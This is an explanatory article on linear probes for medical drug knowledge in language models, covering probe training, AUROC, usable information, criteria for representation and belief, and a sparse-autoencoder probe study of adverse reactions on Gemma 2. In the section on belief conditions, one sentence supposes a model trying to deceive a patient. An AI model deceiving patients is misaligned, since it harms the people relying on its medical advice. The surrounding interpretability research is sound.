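# Probes for medical factual knowledge in clinical language models

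## What a linear probe is and why it is tried on drug knowledge

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. Since 2025, several groups have trained probes on clinical language models, which here means both general and medically trained language models used or tested on medical text. Some of this work concerns medicines and the harm they can do.

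One way to test whether a language model "knows" that ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut is to ask it. In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) asked a model a yes/no question about each pair of drug and condition, including gastrointestinal bleeding, and recorded the probability of the answer. The other way is to give the model the drug's name, ignore any text it would generate, and check whether the numbers inside the model differ systematically between drugs that cause bleeding and drugs that do not. Berkowitz and colleagues did this too, on Google's Gemma 2. *Schrödinger's tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2022), a review of research on grammar in language models, makes the same distinction between testing behaviour and testing representations. A behavioural test of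 grammar might compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", whereas a probe does not use these output probabilities.

Bleeding of this kind is an adverse drug reaction, a harmful and unintended effect of a medicine. Such reactions add to illness, hospital admissions and costs. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, depends heavily on voluntary reports, but many people never report reactions, or they report late and leave things out. The remaining evidence is scattered across clinical trials, patient records and social media. Language models learn from a good deal of text about medicines in training, so a reliable way to extract their drug knowledge could help extend the lists of known drug and reaction pairs that safety researchers use. Berkowitz and colleagues have this use in mind.

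### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Drug names often split into several tokens. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also split in different ways. The first or last token of a name may therefore not be enough to identify the drug.

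Each token then gets a vector, an ordered list of numbers, from a lookup table known as the embedding layer. At this stage the vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Next comes a stack of layers, each with its own trained weights and each with two main parts. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for a drug name can take up something from the words before it. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a change and adds it:

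new vector = old vector + change

The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer takes as input and adds to. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer.

These later vectors are more interesting than the lookup table because they vary with context, as the abbreviation "ER" shows. In *Probing Biomedical Embeddings from Language Models* (2019), Jin, Cohen and colleagues collected 124 mentions of "ER" from biomedical abstracts. It meant the estrogen receptor in 47 of them, the endoplasmic reticulum (a structure inside cells) in 70 and the emergency room in 4. A lookup table gives every mention the same vector. When Jin and colleagues plotted the vectors that several models had computed in context, mentions with the same meaning clustered together, more clearly in models with biomedical training than in general ones.

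Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used Qwen 2.5 7B, a general model from Alibaba with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. In this model, a drug name of three tokens produces 84 vectors, one for each token at each layer, or about 300,000 numbers. These are easy enough to collect. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026), an overview for clinicians, describes a routine that copies each vector during the model's computation without changing that computation.

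A probe needs one vector per example, so researchers have to choose how to get it from the model's activations. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used the activation at the final token of each medical claim. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all input tokens, while Khwaja and colleagues summed them over the tokens that name a group of drugs. Researchers also have to choose a layer, and most studies train a separate probe at each of many layers and compare them.

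### The probe and its training

For a yes/no property the probe is a single formula:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a number added to that sum. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, it maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12. The result, p, is the probe's estimated probability that the case is positive, for instance that the drug causes gastrointestinal bleeding. This method is logistic regression. For properties with more than two values, such as the four grades of evidence that Tayebi Arasteh studied, the formula has a separate set of weights for each value.

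"Linear" means that the probe can only weight the numbers in an activation and add them up, so it may miss information that the activation contains. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the file's raw code contains more information than the visible picture, but a person could recognise the lion quickly only from the picture. A linear probe detects information that the network has put into a similarly usable form.

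To train the probe, researchers need labelled examples: a list of drugs, say, with y = 1 for those that cause bleeding and y = 0 for those that do not. A program then adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + a penalty on large weights

The penalty is largest for a confident wrong estimate. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. Alain and Bengio note that this kind of problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

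A high score on the training examples is very weak evidence that a probe works, because a probe with 3,584 weights can almost always separate a few hundred examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The probe has to be judged on held-out data, meaning cases that were not used in training. With plenty of examples, researchers can use three separate sets. Tayebi Arasteh divided 20,611 graded medical claims into 14,425 for training, 3,093 for choosing the best layer and 3,093 for the final test. The middle set matters because the best of several dozen layers will look good partly by luck, and choosing it on the test cases inflates the reported score. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, chose layers on the held-out exam questions in their main experiment, so those figures are probably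 too high, though probably not by much, since a median of eight layers performed about as well as the best one, within the margin of error.

Lists of drugs with known reactions rarely contain thousands of entries, and setting aside a large test set would leave too little data for training. Researchers usually use cross-validation instead. Basu and colleagues used five folds on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. They divided the cases into five parts of 80, trained a probe on four parts and scored the fifth, then repeated this until they had scored every part. Each case was therefore scored by a probe that had not been trained on it. Berkowitz and colleagues ran the five-fold procedure ten times, training 50 probes for each reaction, so that their results depended less on any one division of the data.

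None of this helps if near-copies of a case appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe can then recognise the case without having learned anything general. Mishra and colleagues paired each exam question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, and kept both versions in the same set.

### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Nearly all of these studies report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

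Suppose a probe scores five drugs. The two that cause bleeding get 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each drug that causes bleeding with each one that doesn't gives six pairs. The drug at 0.9 scores higher than all three of the drugs that don't cause bleeding, and the drug at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The drug that causes bleeding therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

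Only the order matters. If the probe had given every drug half its score, the AUROC would still be 0.83, so a high value does not show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. Nor does it settle where to draw the line. With a cutoff of 0.5, this probe would miss one of the two dangerous drugs and raise a false alarm over a harmless one, getting three of five right. And with so few cases a single swapped pair moves the AUROC by 0.17, which is worth remembering when a reference list has only a few dozen drugs for a given reaction. (Some authors, Tayebi Arasteh among them, print AUROC on a scale of 100, so that 71.8 stands for 0.718.)

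A good score on held-out cases shows that the label is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from the activations. It is harder to establish whether this counts as knowledge.

### Why medicine is interested

Probes are tried on drug knowledge mainly because a model's wrong answer may read just as well as a correct one, and an incorrect dose or a missed reason to avoid a drug can cause serious harm. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up drug names by attaching real endings to invented stems. Language models treated one of them, "dimicillin", as an antibiotic and described it as a treatment for bacterial infections.

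Asking the model how sure it is does not help much. Tayebi Arasteh, drawing on earlier work, describes the certainty that language models state as weakly calibrated, meaning that it often fails to track whether the answer is right. Asking for the model's reasoning is also a problem because, according to Metzger and colleagues, the explanation may simply be the one that fits best, with no reliable link to what produced the answer. Activations come from an earlier stage than this text. If they separate right answers from wrong ones better than the text does, a probe could warn that an answer may be wrong.

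A probe also takes less compute than generating an answer. It needs one forward pass, a single run of the input through the layers, while generation takes a pass for every token. Some methods of checking need several answers. One that Mishra and colleagues used for comparison generates a fixed answer and three random ones and counts how often they agree. However, reading off the probability of "Yes" after a yes/no question also takes only one pass, so a probe is worth training only if it is more accurate than that.

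### Earlier work and the models in use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammar and meaning. A year later, Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probes" for classifiers they used in image recognition, comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Jin and colleagues applied the idea to biomedical text in 2019, testing whether frozen models encoded relations such as which drug treats which disease. A separate line of work, also called probing, ignored activations and had models fill in blanks. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) turned general facts into sentences with a missing word, and *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) did the same with 49,000 biomedical facts, called BioLAMA. The best model tested on BioLAMA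 got 7.28% right with its first guess and 18.51% within its first five. Its guesses also depended too much on the wording of the sentence. For symptoms, it tended to answer headache or pain, whatever the disease. *Rewire-then-Probe* (2021) introduced a similar collection at about the same time, with a method that also works layer by layer. The models in these studies were relatives of BERT, a small language model from 2018, and their scores are little evidence of what current models know.

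Present studies cover both general and medically trained models. Tayebi Arasteh's study has the widest selection, with 22 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (a model's trained numbers). Twelve are general models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Six have medical training, among them BioMistral, Meditron and MedGemma, and four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The medical models are often general ones trained further on medical text. OpenBioLLM and Med42, for example, started as Llama models. The extra training may not change much for basic drug facts. When Khwaja and colleagues asked models which of two compounds belongs to a given class of drugs, OpenBioLLM-8B got 92% right and the general Llama-3.1-8B got 90%.

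The models in the published probe studies all have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them. Probing requires either open weights or the company's cooperation, because an outsider who can only send questions to a model cannot see its activations. Basu and colleagues chose Qwen because it is freely available. Mo and colleagues also tested their invented drug names on closed models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but could examine internals only in open ones. For now, only the company that owns a closed commercial model can check whether a finding from an open model of 7 or 8 billion parameters also holds for its own.

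## Deciding what a probe result is meant to show

A probe that gives ibuprofen a high score for gastrointestinal bleeding could support several claims about the model, some much stronger than others. Belinkov points out that researchers have taken good probe scores as signs of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the word. For drug knowledge, five claims are worth keeping apart:

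| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A classifier can predict the reaction from the drug's name | Correct predictions for unseen names from the text alone, with no language model involved |
| A probe can predict it from the activations | Correct predictions for drugs that were not in the probe's training set |
| The reaction is easier to predict from the activations than from the text | A better score on the same unseen drugs than a comparable classifier gets from the text, or an equal score from fewer labelled examples |
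| The model uses this information | A change in its answers when researchers alter that part of the activations and leave the rest alone |
| The model states the fact reliably | Correct answers to direct questions, reworded questions and questions about what follows from the fact |

The claims are only roughly in order of strength, so each needs its own evidence. A model may correctly output that ibuprofen causes bleeding even though a linear probe finds nothing, because the information is at a token nobody checked or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. The information may also affect which painkiller the model recommends, even if the model answers a direct question about it incorrectly.

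### Why "the information is there" is a weak claim

It is tempting to say that a successful probe has found information about bleeding "in" the activations. This is true, but it would also be true of almost any network, for a reason that comes from information theory. The mutual information between a label Y and an input X is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If 50 of 100 drugs cause bleeding, the label of a drug picked at random has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. The name identifies the drug, and the reference set (the labelled drug and reaction pairs that researchers use as an answer key) has one label for each drug. Knowing the name therefore leaves no uncertainty, so the name carries 1 bit of information about the label.

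By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of the field, no computation on X can add to its information about Y:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X), for any function f

A language model with fixed weights is a function of this kind, so the activations it computes from a drug's name carry no more information about the drug's reactions than the name does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that they also carry no less, under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. One could then in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the computation has lost no information. Their proof concerned BERT but doesn't depend on its training, so it would also apply to a network with random weights, as long as the network gave every sentence its own vectors.

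A model's representation of the name "ibuprofen" has no more mutual information with the drug's pharmacology than the name itself does, even though the model was trained on text about ibuprofen. This is because mutual information is calculated as if the observer already had the complete answer key and could look up the answer from the name alone. What the model learned in training helps only an observer who lacks the key and has to predict the answer.

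*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of ideas about representation in several fields, gives a biological parallel. The signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder could extract that identity.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with one who can use only certain predictors. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the classical sense the messages contain the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. A reader who cannot decrypt them learns next to nothing. Usable information is defined as

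I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of predictors the observer may use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average −log p that any of them can reach, where p is the probability given to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic-regression probes, H_V(Y | X) is the minimum of the loss used to train a probe, without the penalty on large weights and averaged over the whole population of drugs instead of the training examples.

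For the 100 drugs above, a predictor that ignores the input can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit per drug. Suppose the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. Its loss is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the activations hold 0.68 bits of usable information per drug.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Decrypting a message adds usable information, and a language model may do something similar when it turns a drug's name into a vector close to those of pharmacologically similar drugs. Saying that a fact is easier to predict from the activations than from the text is therefore a claim about the model, unlike saying only that the fact is present in the activations.

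To show that a model's activations carry information beyond a drug name's spelling, researchers have to test the activations and the spelling with comparable predictors. They must first choose how to convert the name into numbers, for instance by counting letter fragments, and a poor choice makes the activations look more informative than they are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a suitable measure of the usable information one variable adds to another, which here would be what the activations add to the spelling.

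Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a less accurate one underestimates the information in the activations. They were not worried that a complex probe might learn the task itself, since mutual information does not distinguish learning the task from finding the information. The usual case for simple probes, as Belinkov describes it, is that a complex one may work out features that the model never uses.

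The two sides want to measure different things. The bigger probe is the right choice for estimating mutual information, but the theorem already establishes the answer without training one. Pimentel and colleagues recognized this themselves and urged future work to focus on how easily a probe can extract the information.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in eleven languages, and compared this with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's estimate was higher in only five of the languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty, even though in theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activations also identify the word. They attributed the negative results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. A real probe therefore always measures usable information, which is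 limited by the type of probe and the number of labels.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels as well as how accurately it predicts them. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. For 100 drugs split evenly between two labels, sending the labels one by one takes 100 bits. If the activations follow the labels in a simple way, Alice can send far fewer bits, because a probe can predict most of the labels from the activations. A pattern that takes a complex probe or a lot of data to learn saves fewer bits, even if the final accuracy is the same.

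If a property is easy to extract, the model may also be more likely to use it, though the evidence is mixed. Belinkov cites one study in which models' predictions were more consistent with a property when its description length was short. Another found that the features on which probes scored well were not the ones that mattered when researchers trained the model further on the same task.

### One hundred drugs with random vectors

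A small example shows why a probe can fit even random labels in training, and what a held-out score adds. Suppose we label 50 of 100 drugs as causing bleeding and give each of the 100 a vector of random numbers that carry no medical information. Each vector has 3,584 numbers, the length of an activation in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A linear classifier will still fit the labels perfectly. It needs weights w such that w · h is +1 for every drug that causes bleeding and −1 for every drug that does not, which gives 100 equations with 3,584 unknowns. Random vectors of this length are practically certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. The same holds for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways of labelling the drugs, so the training AUROC is 1.0 whichever labels are used.

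If we train the probe on 80 of the drugs and test it on the other 20, the expected AUROC is 0.5. The test drugs' vectors are independent of everything in the training set, so a harmless drug is as likely to get a high score as a dangerous one. With ten harmless and ten dangerous drugs in the test set, the standard deviation of the AUROC is about 0.13, so roughly one test in six would reach 0.63 or more by chance.

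So neither a perfect fit in training nor the presence of information is evidence of knowledge. These random vectors contain the full bit of information about bleeding, because each drug has its own vector and anyone with the complete table could look up the label. But they can't be used to predict the label of a drug missing from the table. Pimentel and colleagues make a similar point about random word vectors, which a probe could learn to interpret only from a dataset containing every word in the vocabulary.

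Researchers have to keep near-copies out of the test set here too. If each drug appeared in ten sentences with the same random vector, a probe tested on new sentences about the same drugs would score close to 1.0 by memorizing the vectors, so researchers have to put all of a drug's sentences on the same side of the train-test split.

A held-out score well above 0.5, on enough drugs, shows that some regularity, absent from random vectors, connects the vectors of different drugs with the label. That regularity need not be about harm. For example, the names ibuprofen and ketoprofen share an ending, and even a network with random weights would pass some of this resemblance on to its activations. Belinkov notes that probes have extracted a significant amount of information from randomised models, which is one reason researchers add control tasks and text baselines.

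### What the probe learns from its own labels

Even when spelling has no effect, a correct prediction may depend heavily on the labels used to train the probe. Suppose the training set includes naproxen, diclofenac and ketorolac, all labelled as causing gastrointestinal bleeding, and the test set includes ibuprofen. The model may have learned only that these four names appear in similar sentences about pain and inflammation, and so gives them similar vectors. The probe will then give ibuprofen a high score, although the link to bleeding came from the labels and not from the model.

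Kulmizev and Nivre raise the same problem for grammar. They cite experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe could decode verb tense even from a model whose training data contained verbs in only one tense. The model had no reason to learn the distinction, so the probe probably learned it from its own training data.

The claim that a model knows about the link between ibuprofen and bleeding depends heavily on whether the probe found that information in the model or learned the task from its training labels. The strict information-theoretic view treats the two as the same. A probe that works after ten labelled drugs has had less opportunity to learn pharmacology from the labels than one that needs several hundred, so scores at several training sizes would be more informative than a single score.

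### Conditions for a representation or a belief

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three philosophical criteria for whether an internal state represents something: information, use and misrepresentation.

The information criterion requires that a pattern of activations carry information about the property. Harding accepts a probe's success on unseen inputs as evidence of this, because a coincidental correlation would not generalise. Her account also implies that a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding a whole set of vectors. Saying that the activation for "ibuprofen" encodes a risk of bleeding therefore means that it falls on one side of a boundary separating the activations for many drugs.

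Under the use criterion, the model must rely on that information to perform its task. To test this, researchers reduce the information about bleeding in ibuprofen's activation, leave the rest unchanged and check whether the model's answers get worse. Leaving the rest unchanged is hard because the activation also encodes that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory. Many anti-inflammatories cause bleeding, so removing the information about bleeding may damage the information about drug class. Reducing the information is also hard because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the activation. Harding therefore asks that the intervention reduce the information for every plausible probe, not just the one researchers trained.

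Misrepresentation means that the activation could in principle be wrong about the property and cause errors in the rest of the model. If ibuprofen's activation fell on the "no bleeding" side in some context, we would expect the model to treat the drug as safe for someone with a stomach ulcer. Harding includes this criterion because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That may be right for a general theory, but in medicine people most want the errors explained, and a probe study of only correct answers cannot explain them.

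Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for something closer to belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions apply to whole statements, such as "ibuprofen can cause gastrointestinal bleeding", and to the internal representation a model might use to mark them as true or false. The simplest candidate for this representation is a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

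If this direction represents accuracy, a probe along it should rate the ibuprofen statement as true, along with other settled facts that the model has probably learned. Disputed side effects can't be used for this test because there is no agreed answer to check the probe against. However, the truth of settled facts coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. For drugs, the direction might instead track how often a medicine and a condition appear together in text. The probe would then be right that ibuprofen can cause bleeding, but it could also rate ibuprofen as a cause of headache, which it treats.

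A coherent probe that rates "ibuprofen can cause gastrointestinal bleeding" as true should rate its negation as false and a rewording as true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, their probes' accuracy at identifying true statements fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and training method, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. A probe trained on bare drug names cannot be tested for coherence, because a name contains no statement to negate.

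Uniformity requires the same direction to work across subjects, from bleeding to liver injury to doses. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Without uniformity, a probe's success on well-known reactions is little evidence that it will work on a reaction where nobody knows the answer.

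The use condition is close to Harding's but harder to check. If researchers change the grammatical number of "people" inside a model from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". The expected effect of making the ibuprofen statement look false to the model is less obvious, because the output also depends on what the model is using its belief for. A model trying to advise a patient well would give worse advice, but a model trying to deceive the patient would also become worse at deceiving them.

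### Whether a weaker notion of knowledge is enough

Much of this is arguably more than a practical user needs. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, some much weaker than others. One defines knowledge as true belief, with a strict notion of belief. To know that ibuprofen can cause bleeding, a model would have to be confident of it, accept everything that logically follows from it and accept nothing that contradicts it. Another, a pragmatic definition taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires the belief to lead to correct predictions on relevant matters, but only with high probability. One such prediction would be that a person with a bleeding ulcer should generally avoid ibuprofen.

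The pragmatic standard seems more sensible for medicine, but most probe results do not meet even that standard. Fierro and colleagues observe that studies of knowledge in language models have commonly counted a single correct completion as knowledge without checking related facts. A probe for one reaction does not check related facts either.

Baker and colleagues are similarly tolerant about what counts as a representation. Some researchers call an internal state a representation if it carries information. Others also require that the information be in a usable form, or that the system actually use it. Baker and colleagues do not regard the stricter notions as more correct, because each notion suits different research. They acknowledge that the first is very loose, since it implies that green leaves represent past sunlight.

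The right standard for a drug probe depends on how its results will be used. A safety team deciding which drugs to investigate first needs good predictions for unseen drugs, better than it could get from the names alone. For this ranking, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information or whether the probe learned part of it from the labels. Engineers who plan to correct a model's advice by altering its activations do need evidence that the model uses the information. A pharmacist who types in a question sees only the model's answer, and a high probe score doesn't show that the answer is right.

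## Training a probe to predict adverse reactions from drug names

Berkowitz and colleagues intended their probes to rank drugs by how likely they are to cause a given harm. In a February 2025 preprint, they tested whether a classifier can predict four adverse reactions using only what a language model computes from a drug's name. The AUROC was above 0.9 for all four. How much this shows about the model depends a good deal on the labels.

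### The reference set

The probe's labels come from a list that Ryan, Schuemie and colleagues (2013) compiled in *Defining a Reference Set to Support Methodological Research in Drug Safety* to test statistical methods that search patient records and side-effect reports for signs of harm. Ryan's team reviewed the medical literature and used software to search the official product labels of medicines. The list has 399 pairs, each matching a drug with one of four outcomes: acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack or bleeding in the upper digestive tract. For 165 pairs, the positive controls, there is evidence that the drug can cause the outcome. The other 234 are negative controls, for which the team found no such evidence.

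The list covers 181 drugs, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, which used it to test methods for detecting side effects. They include antibiotics, anti-inflammatory painkillers, antidepressants, and medicines for high blood pressure, epilepsy and diabetes. Labeling every drug for every outcome would give 724 pairs, so the list leaves out nearly half, presumably because the evidence on them was inconclusive. Omitting them is sensible for an answer key, but it probably makes the test too easy. A probe's score on the clear pairs may overstate how well it would rank the unclear ones, which are the pairs a safety team needs help with.

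Winnenburg and Shah (2016), in *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*, give counts for each outcome. Their counts are slightly lower than the original ones because they kept only the 374 of 399 pairs whose drugs they could match to a standard international classification.

| Outcome | Positive controls | Negative controls | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
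| Acute kidney injury | 23 | 59 | 28% |
| Acute liver injury | 79 | 33 | 71% |
| Heart attack | 33 | 61 | 35% |
| Upper gastrointestinal bleeding | 24 | 62 | 28% |

The evidence behind the positive controls also differs, though all of them are labelled "yes". Randomised trials support most of the controls for kidney injury and bleeding. Ryan and colleagues found that most of those for liver injury and heart attack rest only on case reports, which are doctors' published accounts of individual patients.

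A yes/no label leaves out how often the reaction happens, at what dose and in whom. Paracetamol, for example, is safe for the liver at normal doses but can destroy it in an overdose. Some risks grow with the length of treatment, and others appear only when a patient takes two drugs together. Ryan's team could not add the size of each risk to the list because published estimates varied too much. A probe trained on these labels can at best learn that a drug is a recognised cause of bleeding, not whether one patient in fifty bleeds or one in fifty thousand, which a doctor would need to know.

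### Errors in the negative controls

The negative controls are drugs for which a search found no evidence of harm to the organ in question, but nobody has shown that they are safe for that organ. Case reports counted as evidence only if the textbook *Drug-Induced Diseases* cited them, so a pair could end up as a negative control even though reports of harm existed.

A 2016 check of the medical literature found that 21 of 233 negative controls did not meet the list's own criteria. For another 19, it found case reports or observational studies linking the drug to the outcome. In total, 40 pairs, or 17% of the negative controls, are wrong or may be wrong.

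The antibiotic gatifloxacin, for example, is a negative control for liver injury, although the other fluoroquinolones are positive controls. A medical journal had published a case of possible liver failure from gatifloxacin in 2002. A probe that gave gatifloxacin a high score would be penalized, perhaps wrongly.

This is a common problem in drug safety research. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors*, a study of hormone-blocking cancer drugs, used twelve common complaints as negative controls, then found that five were established effects of the drugs or of the hormone changes they cause. Some researchers have tried to produce negatives on a larger scale, but *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* lists only 2,330 negative pairs, compared with 141,729 positive ones. *Identifying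 true negative drugs to support research in drug safety*, from the laboratory of Nicholas Tatonetti, the probe study's last author, describes the shortage of negatives and proposes a computational method to address it.

*Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* uses a stricter rule, accepting a reaction as a negative control only if no drug in the same class has that reaction on its label. This rule would have excluded gatifloxacin, but it ties the probe's labels more closely to drug classes, so a probe could do well by recognising the class.

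### From a drug name to 131,072 features

Berkowitz and colleagues used Gemma-2-9b-it, a version of Gemma 2 that Google trained to follow instructions. They chose it because the Gemma Scope collection already included sparse autoencoders for it. The model has 42 layers, and each activation vector has 3,584 numbers. The researchers gave the model each drug's name and collected the activations after layers 9, 20 and 31.

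A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. The reason for doing this is that language models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. Each number then takes part in many unrelated concepts, an arrangement known as superposition, and is hard to interpret by itself. The autoencoder works in two steps:

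features = JumpReLU(W₁ · h + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ · features + b₂

Here h is the activation, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are trained weights. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction close to h while penalising the number of active features. If this works, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

The autoencoders in the drug study turn 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features, only a tiny share of which are active at once. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used a Gemma Scope autoencoder of the same width, in which an average of 114 features are active for each token. Google trained these autoencoders without any drug labels, so only the classifier on top of the features depends on the reference set.

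Each token of a drug name has a value for each of 131,072 features. To get one vector per drug, Berkowitz and colleagues took the highest value of each feature across the tokens. If a feature has the values 0, 4.1 and 0 on the three tokens of a name, its pooled value is 4.1. Pooling gives short and long names vectors of the same length, but it discards token order. It also keeps any feature that is active on just one fragment of the name, whatever that fragment means.

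The classifier is the logistic regression described earlier, with the pooled features in place of the activation. It is linear in the features but not in the activations, because JumpReLU comes between the two. A good score therefore shows that a weighted sum of the features can predict the reaction, but not necessarily that a weighted sum of the original 3,584 numbers could.

With so many weights and so few drugs, the penalty in the loss matters a lot. Berkowitz and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σ |βⱼ| to the loss, where βⱼ is the weight on feature j. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. Its effect weakens as a weight gets smaller, so most weights end up small but not zero. The L1 penalty shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones, so a feature that doesn't improve the predictions enough ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The classifier therefore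 selects features as it trains, and researchers can look up what the remaining features respond to. λ controls how strict the selection is. In general, the classifier keeps no more features than it has training drugs, so the kidney probe would use at most a few dozen of the 131,072 features.

### The scores

Berkowitz and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each outcome and tested it with five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the labels among the drugs, repeats the whole procedure and records how often the shuffled labels give a score as high as the real ones. Finally, they computed an AUROC from the probabilities of the model's answers to their yes/no question. The results for layer 9 were as follows:

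| Outcome | AUROC of the probe | p-value against shuffled labels | p-value against the yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.957 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Acute liver injury | 0.902 | below 0.001 | 0.789 |
| Heart attack | 0.954 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.963 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

These scores are very high for a classifier trained on fewer than a hundred drugs and tested on different ones.

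The scores are not precise to three decimals. A test fold for kidney injury contains about 16 drugs, only four or five of them positive, and all ten repetitions use the same 80 or so drugs. A standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for both kidney and liver injury. The gap between 0.957 for kidney injury and 0.902 for liver injury could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the model encodes more about kidney injury than about liver injury.

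The permutation test rules out the possibility that the features are unrelated to the labels. It cannot show what connects them, because shuffling breaks every connection, including any through drug classes or the endings of drug names. The p-value for kidney injury is also strangely high. If 82 drugs were in random order, the AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 around 0.5, which puts 0.957 more than six standard deviations out. Shuffled labels should almost never reach that, yet a p-value of 0.020 means that about one shuffle in fifty did. Perhaps the shuffled runs varied far more than a random order would, or there were very few of them. The p-value needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

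The probe did significantly better than asking the model a yes/no question for three outcomes, with no detectable difference for liver injury. The comparison favours the probe because the probe was trained on dozens of labelled drugs, while the model answered without any examples. Berkowitz and colleagues also acknowledge that they did little to optimise the wording of the question.

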